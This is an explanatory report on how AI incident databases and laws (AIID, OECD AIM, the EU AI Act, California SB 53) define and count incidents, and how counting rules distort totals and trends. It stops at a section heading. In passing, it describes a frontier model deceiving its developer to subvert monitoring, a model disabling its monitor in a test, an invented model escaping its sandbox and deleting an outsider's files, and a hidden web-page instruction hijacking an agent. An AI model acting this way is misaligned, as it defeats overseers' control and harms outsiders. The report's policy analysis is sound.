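# How counting rules for AI incidents shape harm statistics and risk forecasts

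## What an AI incident count is and who keeps one

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system helped cause harm. Examples include a robotaxi injuring a cyclist, a cloned voice persuading a mother to pay a ransom, and a false facial-recognition match leading police to the wrong man. An AI incident count is the number of such events an organisation has recorded over some period. A counting rule, written or unwritten, determines which events are included and what makes up one entry. The idea comes from older industries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. The practice is recent for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),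 an intergovernmental body, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term".

Two published counts of AI incidents differ widely, though they seem to measure the same thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, based on the AI Incident Database (AIID). The same chapter reports 435 for January 2026 alone, based on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). January was a peak, but AIM's six-month average of 326 a month is still close to the AIID's total for a year. Atherton (2026), an editor at the AIID, reported that its editors added 108 entries from the start of November 2025 to the end of January 2026, one of them about an event from 2020.

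Despite the monitor's name, AIM's figure of 435 excludes hazards, the OECD's word for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The search link that Stanford HAI gives as its source restricts the results to the harm level "AI incident". The AIID's 362 can include events that nearly caused harm. The AIID's count is smaller even though its rule on unrealised harm is wider on paper, so most of the gap must come from how each collection finds its material and turns it into entries.

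### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and, according to its site, is stewarded by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a news article or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes a qualifying event. Stanford HAI considers the resulting records better than automated ones, but they are added more slowly and tilt towards English-language media and highly visible cases. It keeps the AIID as its primary source because the records are stable.

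The OECD runs AIM with an expert group on AI incidents and support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM draws on Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related clusters that arrive daily. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards clusters that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. For example, if two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.

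The OECD's figures for how many incidents and hazards pass this filter vary, from around 10 a day in one place to an average of 30 a day in another. The running total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) rose from about 13,664 at the end of February 2026 to about 19,672 by early December. That is roughly 21 a day, though reprocessing of older events may also have changed the total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in the spring of 2026, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. Quoting AIM's headline total as a number of harms therefore overstates its own incident count by more than half.

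The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is older than either. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. It began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, has since become an open public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes it as manually curated from public sources. Members of the public can submit cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, if an event caused demonstrable harm or if secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A public dispute over an opaque algorithm can therefore be counted even if no injury has been identified. The repository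 is similar in size to the AIID. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AIID and 7,027 from AIM.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify each of the AIID's records by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the European Union's AI Act. Human editors have already chosen the incidents and the tracker adds none, so its totals follow the AIID's counting rule. The model only sorts the incidents into categories. In a pilot on ten incidents, MIT compared eight models with two expert reviewers and judged the approach workable, pending a larger test.

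### From event to statistic

In May 2023 a patient suffered a stroke during a sinus operation, allegedly in part because of TruDi, an AI-enabled surgical navigation system. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case as Incident 1528, one of 148 entries the AIID added between May and July 2026. The entry was added about three years after the operation, and the case could have been missed at several points in between.

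Before an AI incident database could include the stroke, somebody had to connect it with the software. Otherwise, it would count only as a surgical complication. Somebody also had to publish the allegation, because the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC all work from public material. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026, *Time*), Atherton says that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of that coverage reaches the AIID.

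Editors next decide whether to admit an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask them to check that a source describes a specific event, that there was harm or a credible near harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Which incidents enter the database also depends on what editors search for. The twelve incidents numbered 1513 to 1524 all concern Kosovo, because reports about election videos there prompted Atherton to work backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

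The next step is merging, which groups reports of the same event into one record. A report is a single source document, such as a newspaper article or a court filing, and a record is the database's entry for the event, which the AIID calls an incident ID. If ten newspapers cover the stroke and the patient later sues, the AIID should hold one record with eleven or more reports attached. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AIID held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per record. Finding the right record for a new article takes enough work that *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a retrieval system to do it.

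AIM merges duplicate entries automatically. For each new event, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days after it first appears, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If AIM had recorded the stroke in 2023, a news story about a lawsuit two years later might well have produced a second entry. Databases can also group separate events together. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that AIM sometimes captures a composite story as a single entry, and that the AIID occasionally gives one title to a cluster of closely related events.

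AIID editors then date the record, using the date of the event if they can establish it, then the date when harm first occurred, then a filing or first-report date, and the publication date as a last resort. Incident 1528 is dated 19 May 2023, so it raises the total for 2023 long after Stanford HAI published its figure for that year. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the numbers for earlier years keep changing. By contrast, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats incidents as typically recorded by report date, days to months after the event, and estimates the delay to correct for it. Applying that correction to a series already arranged by event date would need care, because the missing cases there belong to recent periods that editors have yet to fill.

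### Near misses, hazards, tests and exposure

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. The AIID calls it "near harm", and Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee stopping a person who is about to transfer money to a voice-cloning scammer.

The OECD's "hazard" is much wider, covering any event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to an incident, however indirectly. In early December 2026, AIM's hazards included the test of an Indian AI-guided strike drone and a warning about Russian disinformation by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Neither entry describes a near miss. The AIID has a separate category, "issue", for reported risks or weaknesses that nobody has yet tied to a harmful or nearly harmful event, and does not count them as incidents.

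In practice, incidents and hazards are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. That same week, AIM listed a case in which a romance scammer used AI-generated pictures to court an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money, much as in Atherton and McGregor's example. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but AIM's language model labelled the case an incident because AI had a direct role in an attempt "narrowly averted". If the model sorted January's news the same way, the 435 incidents include some near misses, even though events labelled as hazards are excluded.

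A test failure is unwanted behaviour by an AI system during an evaluation, a trial or a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A chatbot that gives a hired tester instructions for making a nerve agent has failed the test, even though no member of the public has the instructions. An undeployed system is one that its developer has not yet released to users or put into service. Test failures often involve undeployed systems, but companies also test products that are already on sale, and an unreleased model can raise concern by performing well. For example, AIM's hazards in December 2026 included the discovery of weaknesses in online encryption by unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models under test. The discovery was dangerous even though the models had not malfunctioned.

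Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people or occasions, in which harm could occur. If a robotaxi fleet has 10 injury crashes in one million rides one year and 20 in four million the next, the count doubles while the rate falls from 10 to 5 crashes per million rides. A list of incidents supplies only the numerator of that rate, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adds proxies for exposure from other sources. AIM's live page uses news coverage as the denominator, charting incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. The OECD notes there that this share has fallen, whereas Stanford HAI reads AIM's monthly counts as a "consistent and sharp increase". Both can be true, but the volume of AI news is a poor proxy for the number of people using AI, so the falling share is weak evidence that use has become safer.

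### Who uses the totals

Stanford HAI uses the counts as a gauge of responsible AI, and reports the rise from 233 to 362 alongside its finding that safety benchmarking lags behind deployment. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* republishes the AIID's annual numbers from the AI Index, so the trend shown on all three sites comes from a single dataset.

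Journalists use the totals to show that harm is growing, and in which categories. Booth reported that incidents in the AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Using the MIT tracker's categories, Booth also wrote that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, while those of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The article includes Atherton's caution that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. MIT lists the 2026 *World Disasters Report* among the other publications that have used its tracker.

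The OECD built AIM to give policymakers evidence for debates about AI policy. But when legislators write reporting duties into law, they tend to define their own, narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and the "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither law defines the general term "incident". Official counts under these laws will therefore follow different rules from the public totals.

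Researchers have begun to use incident records to examine what companies disclose about AI risk. One such study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, removed AIM entries without actual harm and merged duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

Insurers have the most direct need for a rate, since a premium has to cover expected losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with the growth in AI use. The index draws on the AIID, notices to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic's figures for banned accounts. The blueprint acknowledges that the AIID creates a spurious link between incidents and AI use, because public attention to AI grows along with its use and brings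 more incidents into the database. The sources also count different units. The AIID adds a single record when several newspapers cover one crash, while a platform may count several notices when several users complain about one post.

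## What the written rules include and exclude

All the rules compared here depend on harm, but the people who apply them have very different information. AIID editors work from public documents. A language model applies the OECD's definitions to each day's news, and governments may adopt those definitions in their own laws. European and American statutes require reports from companies, which can see failures in their own systems that no journalist will hear of. If a statute requires companies to report very little, the events they leave out are unlikely to be recorded elsewhere.

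### The definitions

The AIID defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors (version 2, 1 October 2026) tests for this with five questions. Editors check for a specific event, a causal role for AI, a harm or credible near harm, an identifiable AI system (even if the exact model is unknown), and at least one source that supports the essentials. The source doesn't have to prove them, because the database records public allegations and does not rule on each one.

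In May 2024, the OECD published *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks and separated actual harm from potential harm. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The categories are broad. According to the notes to the definition, health includes psychological harm, property includes a company's financial loss, and disinformation falls under rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of the same harms.

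The OECD defines a "serious AI incident" as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda aligned this wording with the draft of the EU AI Act. The Act's final definition of a "serious incident" is still close to it, but leaves out harm to communities and limits violations of rights to breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.

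The duty to report such incidents falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and some machinery. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers should interpret the duty, which was due to start in August 2026, according to the Commission's consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A separate duty covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their providers can show that they comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though they may choose another route, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the Commission has issued further guidelines on what the term means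 for a model.

American state law uses another term, "critical safety incident". The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) recognises four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The act ties this term to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
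- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act repeats the four kinds in its definitions (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also repeats them (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

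### How AI has to be involved

The AIID applies a but-for test to AI's role, covering a system's omissions and delegated authority as well as its actions and outputs. The AI need not be the only or main cause, and it need not have malfunctioned. For example, a deepfake tool that works as intended can still contribute to a fraud. Atherton and McGregor contrast such cases with one in which a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through an ordinary failure of access controls. The database excludes that event because AI was the purpose of the programme but did not cause the leak.

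The European Commission's draft proposes nearly the same test. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it, and a reasonable likelihood of this is enough. Indirect harm also counts, as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan, or a bank refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score. The draft limits the reporting duty to systems that people use as intended or misuse in foreseeable ways, and leaves out harm caused by users' own unexpected errors. The OECD's definition has no such limit, and its notes expressly cover deliberate misuse.

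Other EU laws reduce the count further. For AI in medical devices, and for high-risk AI in energy, water and parts of finance where companies already report failures under other rules, providers must report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. AI built into cars and aircraft falls outside the article altogether. The stroke during sinus surgery, Incident 1528 in the AIID, would therefore be missing from the AI Act's total had it happened in Europe, and so would every robotaxi crash. Regulators may well learn of both through medical-device and vehicle rules, but the EU total would not be comparable with the AIID's, which includes crashes as typical incidents. Events involving AI in machinery, lifts and toys could be counted twice, because a provider may have to report the same event under both the AI Act and the product rules.

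The three American statutes apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. So they are unlikely to cover a hiring algorithm, a facial-recognition system or a robotaxi's driving software, however much harm it does.

### How serious the harm has to be

Atherton and McGregor set a low threshold for what counts as an incident. A court filing that somebody had to correct, an unjustified account suspension or a brief injury to a person's reputation can all qualify. Ordinary friction does not qualify, however many people it affects. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down add nothing to the count unless the outage caused something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care. The OECD sets no minimum for an ordinary incident and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

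The European Commission's draft treats harm to health as serious if it puts a person in hospital, threatens life or impairs the body even temporarily. Psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant life activities. Property damage should make the item unfit for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. The Act's clause on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", but the Commission interprets it as if it did, and would have providers report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity meets that threshold. One person being wrongly refused a loan seems to fall short of it, yet the draft uses almost exactly that case a few pages earlier to illustrate indirect harm. Two careful companies could therefore read the draft differently, and only one of them would report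 such a case.

Under the American rules, a single bodily injury can count as a critical safety incident if a frontier model was out of control or somebody had tampered with its weights. Amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Most other harms count only if they meet the catastrophic threshold, so a fraud that cost thousands of people their savings could be excluded because the losses fell far short of a billion dollars.

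### Harm that did not happen

The AIID records a near harm if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor illustrate the second condition with a robot that behaves dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, editors should record a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually should not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

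An event stopped by the system's own safeguard usually leaves no near-harm record. Suppose a factory's robots lunge at workers ten times a year, and each time someone hits the power switch. If the press reported every case, the AIID could record ten near harms a year. The factory then fits a sensor that stops the robots automatically. The robots still lunge ten times a year, but the near-harm count falls to zero. The lower count correctly reflects that the workers are safer, but anyone who used it to estimate how often the fault occurs would wrongly conclude that the fault had gone. If the sensor later failed, the next record might be an injury, with no recent near-harm records before it.

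The test also depends on what counts as part of the system. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows as well as software. A passer-by who cuts the power is clearly outside the system. But under the guide's wording, editors could differ on whether a safety driver whose job is to grab the wheel, or a moderator who checks a chatbot's messages before they go out, is an independent rescuer or one of the system's safeguards.

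Under the guide, attempted hacking counts only if there was a real target, a documented chain of events that could credibly have led to harm, and an outside intervention, failed step or independent circumstance that prevented that harm. Excluding probes that were merely blocked keeps routine network noise out of the database, but serious attacks stopped by good automatic defences may also go unrecorded.

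A near harm that an editor admits receives the same kind of incident number as a death. A single field holds the "harmed or nearly harmed" parties, so the standard fields do not show which events ended in harm. One of the classification schemes hosted by the AIID separates harms that occurred from harms that may yet occur, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Anyone counting actual harms has to check the records.

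The OECD's written rule is simpler. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards because they could have led to incidents. This applies no matter who or what prevented the harm, so a case where a robot halts itself before causing harm counts as a hazard. But hazards also include much vaguer risks, so a count of hazards can't be used as a count of near misses.

The EU's AI Act does not require providers to report near misses, although older EU laws cover them. The European Commission notes that under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law, an incident is significant if it has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. The directive on critical infrastructure likewise covers events that could disrupt essential services. If an AI system nearly blacked out a city, the power company might have to notify its cybersecurity regulator, but the event would not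 be counted under the AI Act.

The code for general-purpose models comes closer to near-miss surveillance, but only inside the companies. Providers must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They need to keep information that signals the lead-up to a serious incident before one happens, because it is scattered and easily overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If no serious incident follows, the code's reporting rules do not require providers to send that information to the authorities.

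In the American statutes, the only event that counts without injury or damage is a model's deception of its own developer.

### Tests and unreleased systems

Atherton and McGregor list several kinds of material that editors should presume fall outside the incident collection. These include failures on benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, and proof-of-concept attacks that harm nobody. The list also includes forecasts, general criticism, routine downtime and statistics that cannot be traced to particular events. Editors can still accept a source in any of these groups if it documents a specific event that passes the harm and causation tests.

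This rule classifies failures by whether they had consequences, regardless of their technical severity. If a lawyer's software invents a court case and a colleague deletes it from the draft, that is normally a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the document with the invented case still in it, the error becomes an incident dated to the day of filing. A deceptive video made in a laboratory is usually an issue until someone uses such a video on a real audience. An unreleased system can also cause an incident if its effects reach someone outside the test.

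The OECD's definition of an incident covers the development of AI as well as its use. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before anyone uses the product. Hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life, so the OECD would count a laboratory result that points to plausible harm as a hazard, while the AIID would file it as an issue.

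None of the Commission's examples of a serious incident concerns a system still in testing. Its draft counts misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as malfunctions, but a provider must report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

California exempts deception only when it arises in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If a developer tests whether a model will disable its monitor, and the model does, the developer need not report it as a critical safety incident. If the model does the same during routine coding work inside the company, or in a test of something unrelated, the event may qualify if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the developer files the report, it makes the first judgement on whether the exemption applies and whether the event demonstrates that risk. New York and Illinois copied the exemption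 along with the rest of the definition.

All four categories apply whether or not a model has been released, so companies have to report a qualifying event even if the public has never heard of the model involved. The three statutes define "deploy" to exclude sharing a model with outsiders for evaluation, but the definition of a critical safety incident does not use the word. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model.

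### What makes one entry, and what the public will see

A coordinated campaign can be a single incident in the AIID, but Atherton and McGregor also let editors create a separate record for an event within it if that event has its own date, victim or consequence. A scam network and its best-documented victim can therefore count as two incidents. In the OECD's scheme, small incidents can accumulate into one serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, should count once or many times. Neither the American statutes nor the Commission's draft settles this.

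The AIID and AIM publish individual entries, whereas reports under the new laws go to governments. In the EU, a provider has 15 days to notify the national authority, 10 if somebody has died, and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several member states. The authority then informs the European Commission. The draft guidance does not provide for publishing the reports or a yearly count. It tells providers to send an initial report if they cannot yet say whether a disruption is irreversible, so any published number of notifications could include events that later turned out not to qualify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code for general-purpose models calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the matter is resolved.

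California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public will instead get annual summaries with "anonymized and aggregated information", starting on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York, and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. None of the statutes specifies a breakdown by category, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

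These summaries will be hard to turn into a time series. Each covers the incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, so a backlog could move events from one year to the next. The agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so the total depends partly on staffing. The three states also use the same definition for the same small group of companies. A single event could appear in all three summaries without the names that would let a reader spot the repetition, so adding the state totals together could count it three times.

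A federal reporting rule could cause another break in the states' incident counts. California, Illinois and New York each let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials have designated one. New York requires developers that do this to send it copies of their federal reports. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so their totals could drop after a designation even if the models' behavior didn't change.

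### Six events under every rule

The table below applies the rules to six invented events. A warehouse robot with its own specialised software breaks a worker's wrist. A fraudster clones a man's voice to get money from his mother, but a bank clerk stops her from sending it. A second robot swings towards a worker, detects the fault and halts. A colleague removes an AI-invented citation from a lawyer's document before it is filed. Researchers show in a laboratory, using dummy accounts, that an email assistant can leak private messages. An unreleased frontier model escapes its test environment and deletes files belonging to an unconnected company.

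| Event | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU code: general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot breaks a worker's wrist | Incident | Incident | Yes, if the robot is classed as high-risk | No | No |
| Bank clerk stops a scam transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Robot halts itself | Usually no incident | Hazard | No | No | No |
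| False citation caught in draft | No incident; at most an issue | Hazard, if harm was plausible | No | No | No |
| Laboratory demonstration | Issue | Hazard | No | No | No |
| Unreleased model deletes an outsider's files | Incident | Incident | No | Possibly, if the harm is serious | Only if it also deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk |

No event would count under all five rules. The AIID would record three incidents. The OECD would record two, or six entries if someone combined incidents and hazards. European authorities would receive one report, perhaps two, and the American states would probably receive none.

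Some of these answers are firmer than others. The AIID's guide covers the bank clerk, the self-halting robot and the draft citation almost directly. The OECD's answers for the robot and the citation depend on the word "plausibly", which a strict reader could apply more narrowly. AIM's practice can also depart from the definitions. For example, its language model labelled an interrupted romance scam in Taiwan an incident.

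The American definition has little to do with ordinary damage, as the example of the unreleased model shows. The model escaped its developer's control and destroyed a stranger's property. The event fits none of the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below a billion dollars, even though most people would call it a serious failure. It counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that suggests a risk of catastrophe.

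### Separate tiers or one broad category

Supporters of separate tiers mainly cite the needs of governments. Perset and Aranda want countries to share terms so that they can learn from one another's failures, while each decides which incidents and hazards its own rules should cover. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* aims to give regulators in different jurisdictions the same reference points. A country that counts only deaths and one that counts every hazard can then still compare the cases they both count.

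The European Commission also argues that limiting reports to serious incidents has "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of information that calls for no action. Atherton and McGregor similarly want to avoid setting the threshold for their own database so high that only severe injuries qualify, or so low that every software defect becomes an incident.

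The first argument for putting harms and near misses in one broad category is that investigators can learn from both. Dixon and Frase, in a 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting, use "AI incident" to cover both and would require companies to report all of them, whatever their severity. Sidhu and colleagues, who describe that proposal, also cite the argument that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. A filter that assesses each event separately will miss these harms. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries make near-miss surveillance a formal part of detecting incidents, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

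Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect extensive data on both accidents and near misses, and use it to review single cases and find patterns. Their framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, keeps the OECD's terms "incident" and "hazard" but looks for the causes of both in the same way. For example, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is the same weakness whether or not the agent that reads it then leaks anything.

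Much of this disagreement goes away if collecting events and counting them are treated as separate decisions. The Commission is concerned with which reports reach officials, and Dixon and Frase with what investigators get to see. Neither position requires a published total that mixes deaths with close calls. An agency could collect both, label each entry and publish the figures separately. Readers could then combine them, which is easier than splitting a merged total such as the AIID's. Sidhu and colleagues accept that wider reporting may still burden companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read every report by hand. Neither they nor the Commission quantifies that burden.

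## How a counting rule changes totals and growth rates

A small model shows how a counting rule affects growth rates as well as totals. It treats harms, near misses and test failures as separate classes of event. The number of events that happen in each class is exposure multiplied by the number of events per unit of exposure. Multiplying that by the chance that a database records such an event gives the number recorded. The published total is the sum of the recorded events in the classes that the rule admits.

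In symbols, the count C in year t is

C(t) = Σₖ aₖ(t) × pₖ(t) × rₖ(t) × Eₖ(t)

Here *k* stands for the class, *E* for exposure, *r* for events per unit of exposure and *p* for the share of events that the database records. The counting rule, *a*, is either 1 or 0. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that raw counts do not separate *E*, *r* and *p*. Writing *a* as its own term lets us change the rule while everything else stays the same.

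### One set of events under different rules

Suppose people use a group of AI products 10 million times in year 1 and 15 million times in year 2, while developers run 20,000 tests in year 1 and 90,000 in year 2. Test failures need their own measure of exposure because they depend on how many tests developers run.

| Class | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in number | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
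| Harms | 100 | 120 | +20% | −20% per use |
| Near misses | 300 | 450 | +50% | No change per use |
| Test failures | 600 | 1,800 | +200% | −33% per test |

For now, assume that the database records every event the rule admits, so p is 1. The published totals are then:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Harms and near misses | 400 | 570 | +42.5% |
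| All three classes | 1,000 | 2,370 | +137% |
| Harms only in year 1, then harms and near misses | 100 | 570 | +470% |

In the last row, the rule changed between the years and the total became 5.7 times as large. Most of that rise comes from the 450 near misses, which the earlier rule did not count. If the rule had instead narrowed from harms and near misses to harms only, the total would have fallen by 70%, from 400 to 120.

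Under a fixed rule, the growth of the total is the average of the growth in each class, weighted by the class's share of year 1 entries. In the broadest total, harms have a weight of 10%, near misses 30% and test failures 60%, so growth is 2 + 15 + 120 = 137%. Harms hardly affect the result. The total would have grown by 145% if harms had doubled to 200, and by 125% if there had been no harms at all in year 2.

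*Underwriting the Agent Economy* shows the same sensitivity in real data. Its incident index, which mixes AIID records with lawsuits and company figures, rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level by 2025. Without the OpenAI figures, it would have risen to 2.5 times that level, and without the AIID records, to 5.9 times. The paper acknowledges that the index does not separate near misses from actual harms.

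Every total in the example rose because use and testing grew, although no rate did. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates a similar pattern in conversations where Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The estimated number of failures, in which the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures extend OpenAI's data to every chatbot company. With rough margins of error included, the framework's model gave only a 59% chance that exposure had grown while the failure rate fell.

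### When a bias cancels out

Real databases miss many events. Suppose one records 10% of harms in both years of the example. Its harm-only count goes from 10 to 12, which is still a rise of 20%. The database is wrong about the number of harms by a factor of ten but right about the trend. For one class under a fixed rule,

C(2) ÷ C(1) = [p(2) ÷ p(1)] × [r(2) ÷ r(1)] × [E(2) ÷ E(1)]

and a constant p drops out. *A pragmatic classification framework* relies on this when it compares two periods, on the condition that the way of measuring stays fixed.

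Suppose the number of harms grows by 20%, from 100 to 120, while the share recorded rises from 10% to 15%. The recorded count then grows by 80%, from 10 to 18. Events can drop out at several stages before a database applies its rule, and according to the framework, biases at these stages multiply. A small change at each stage can therefore raise the recorded share this much. If five stages each let through 63% of the events that reach them, about 10% get to the end. Raising each stage's rate to 68.5% brings that to about 15%.

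There are good reasons to expect p to change for AI. The insurance blueprint describes two opposing effects on the AIID. Growing public attention may lead to more incidents being recorded, but journalists may stop covering failures as they become routine. The blueprint says the second effect is probably much larger. Company figures have another problem, since a company that spends more on finding misuse will find more of it. OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Better detection could account for some of the growth in the moderation figures, but these two numbers alone do not show how much.

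These pressures could affect the blueprint's main finding that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. The finding held in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two data series. Those checks show that no single source produces the decline, but they can't remove a bias that several sources share. For the true rate of incidents to have stayed level, the share recorded would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large fall, though the under-reporting suspected in the blueprint would lower the recorded share.

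Self-driving cars are a rare case where researchers can check whether p stays constant, because California requires companies to report collisions during testing. If the AIID recorded a steady share of incidents, its monthly count should roughly follow the official one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a correlation of only 0.123 between the two counts, or 0.199 after allowing for a two-month delay. But the AIID had between zero and four of these incidents a month, so chance would weaken the correlation even if p were constant.

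The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, and its reported collisions dropped to almost nothing. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly as media coverage surged. That rise could easily be chance, but the database did not reflect the drop in collisions.

### When constant biases still distort the trend

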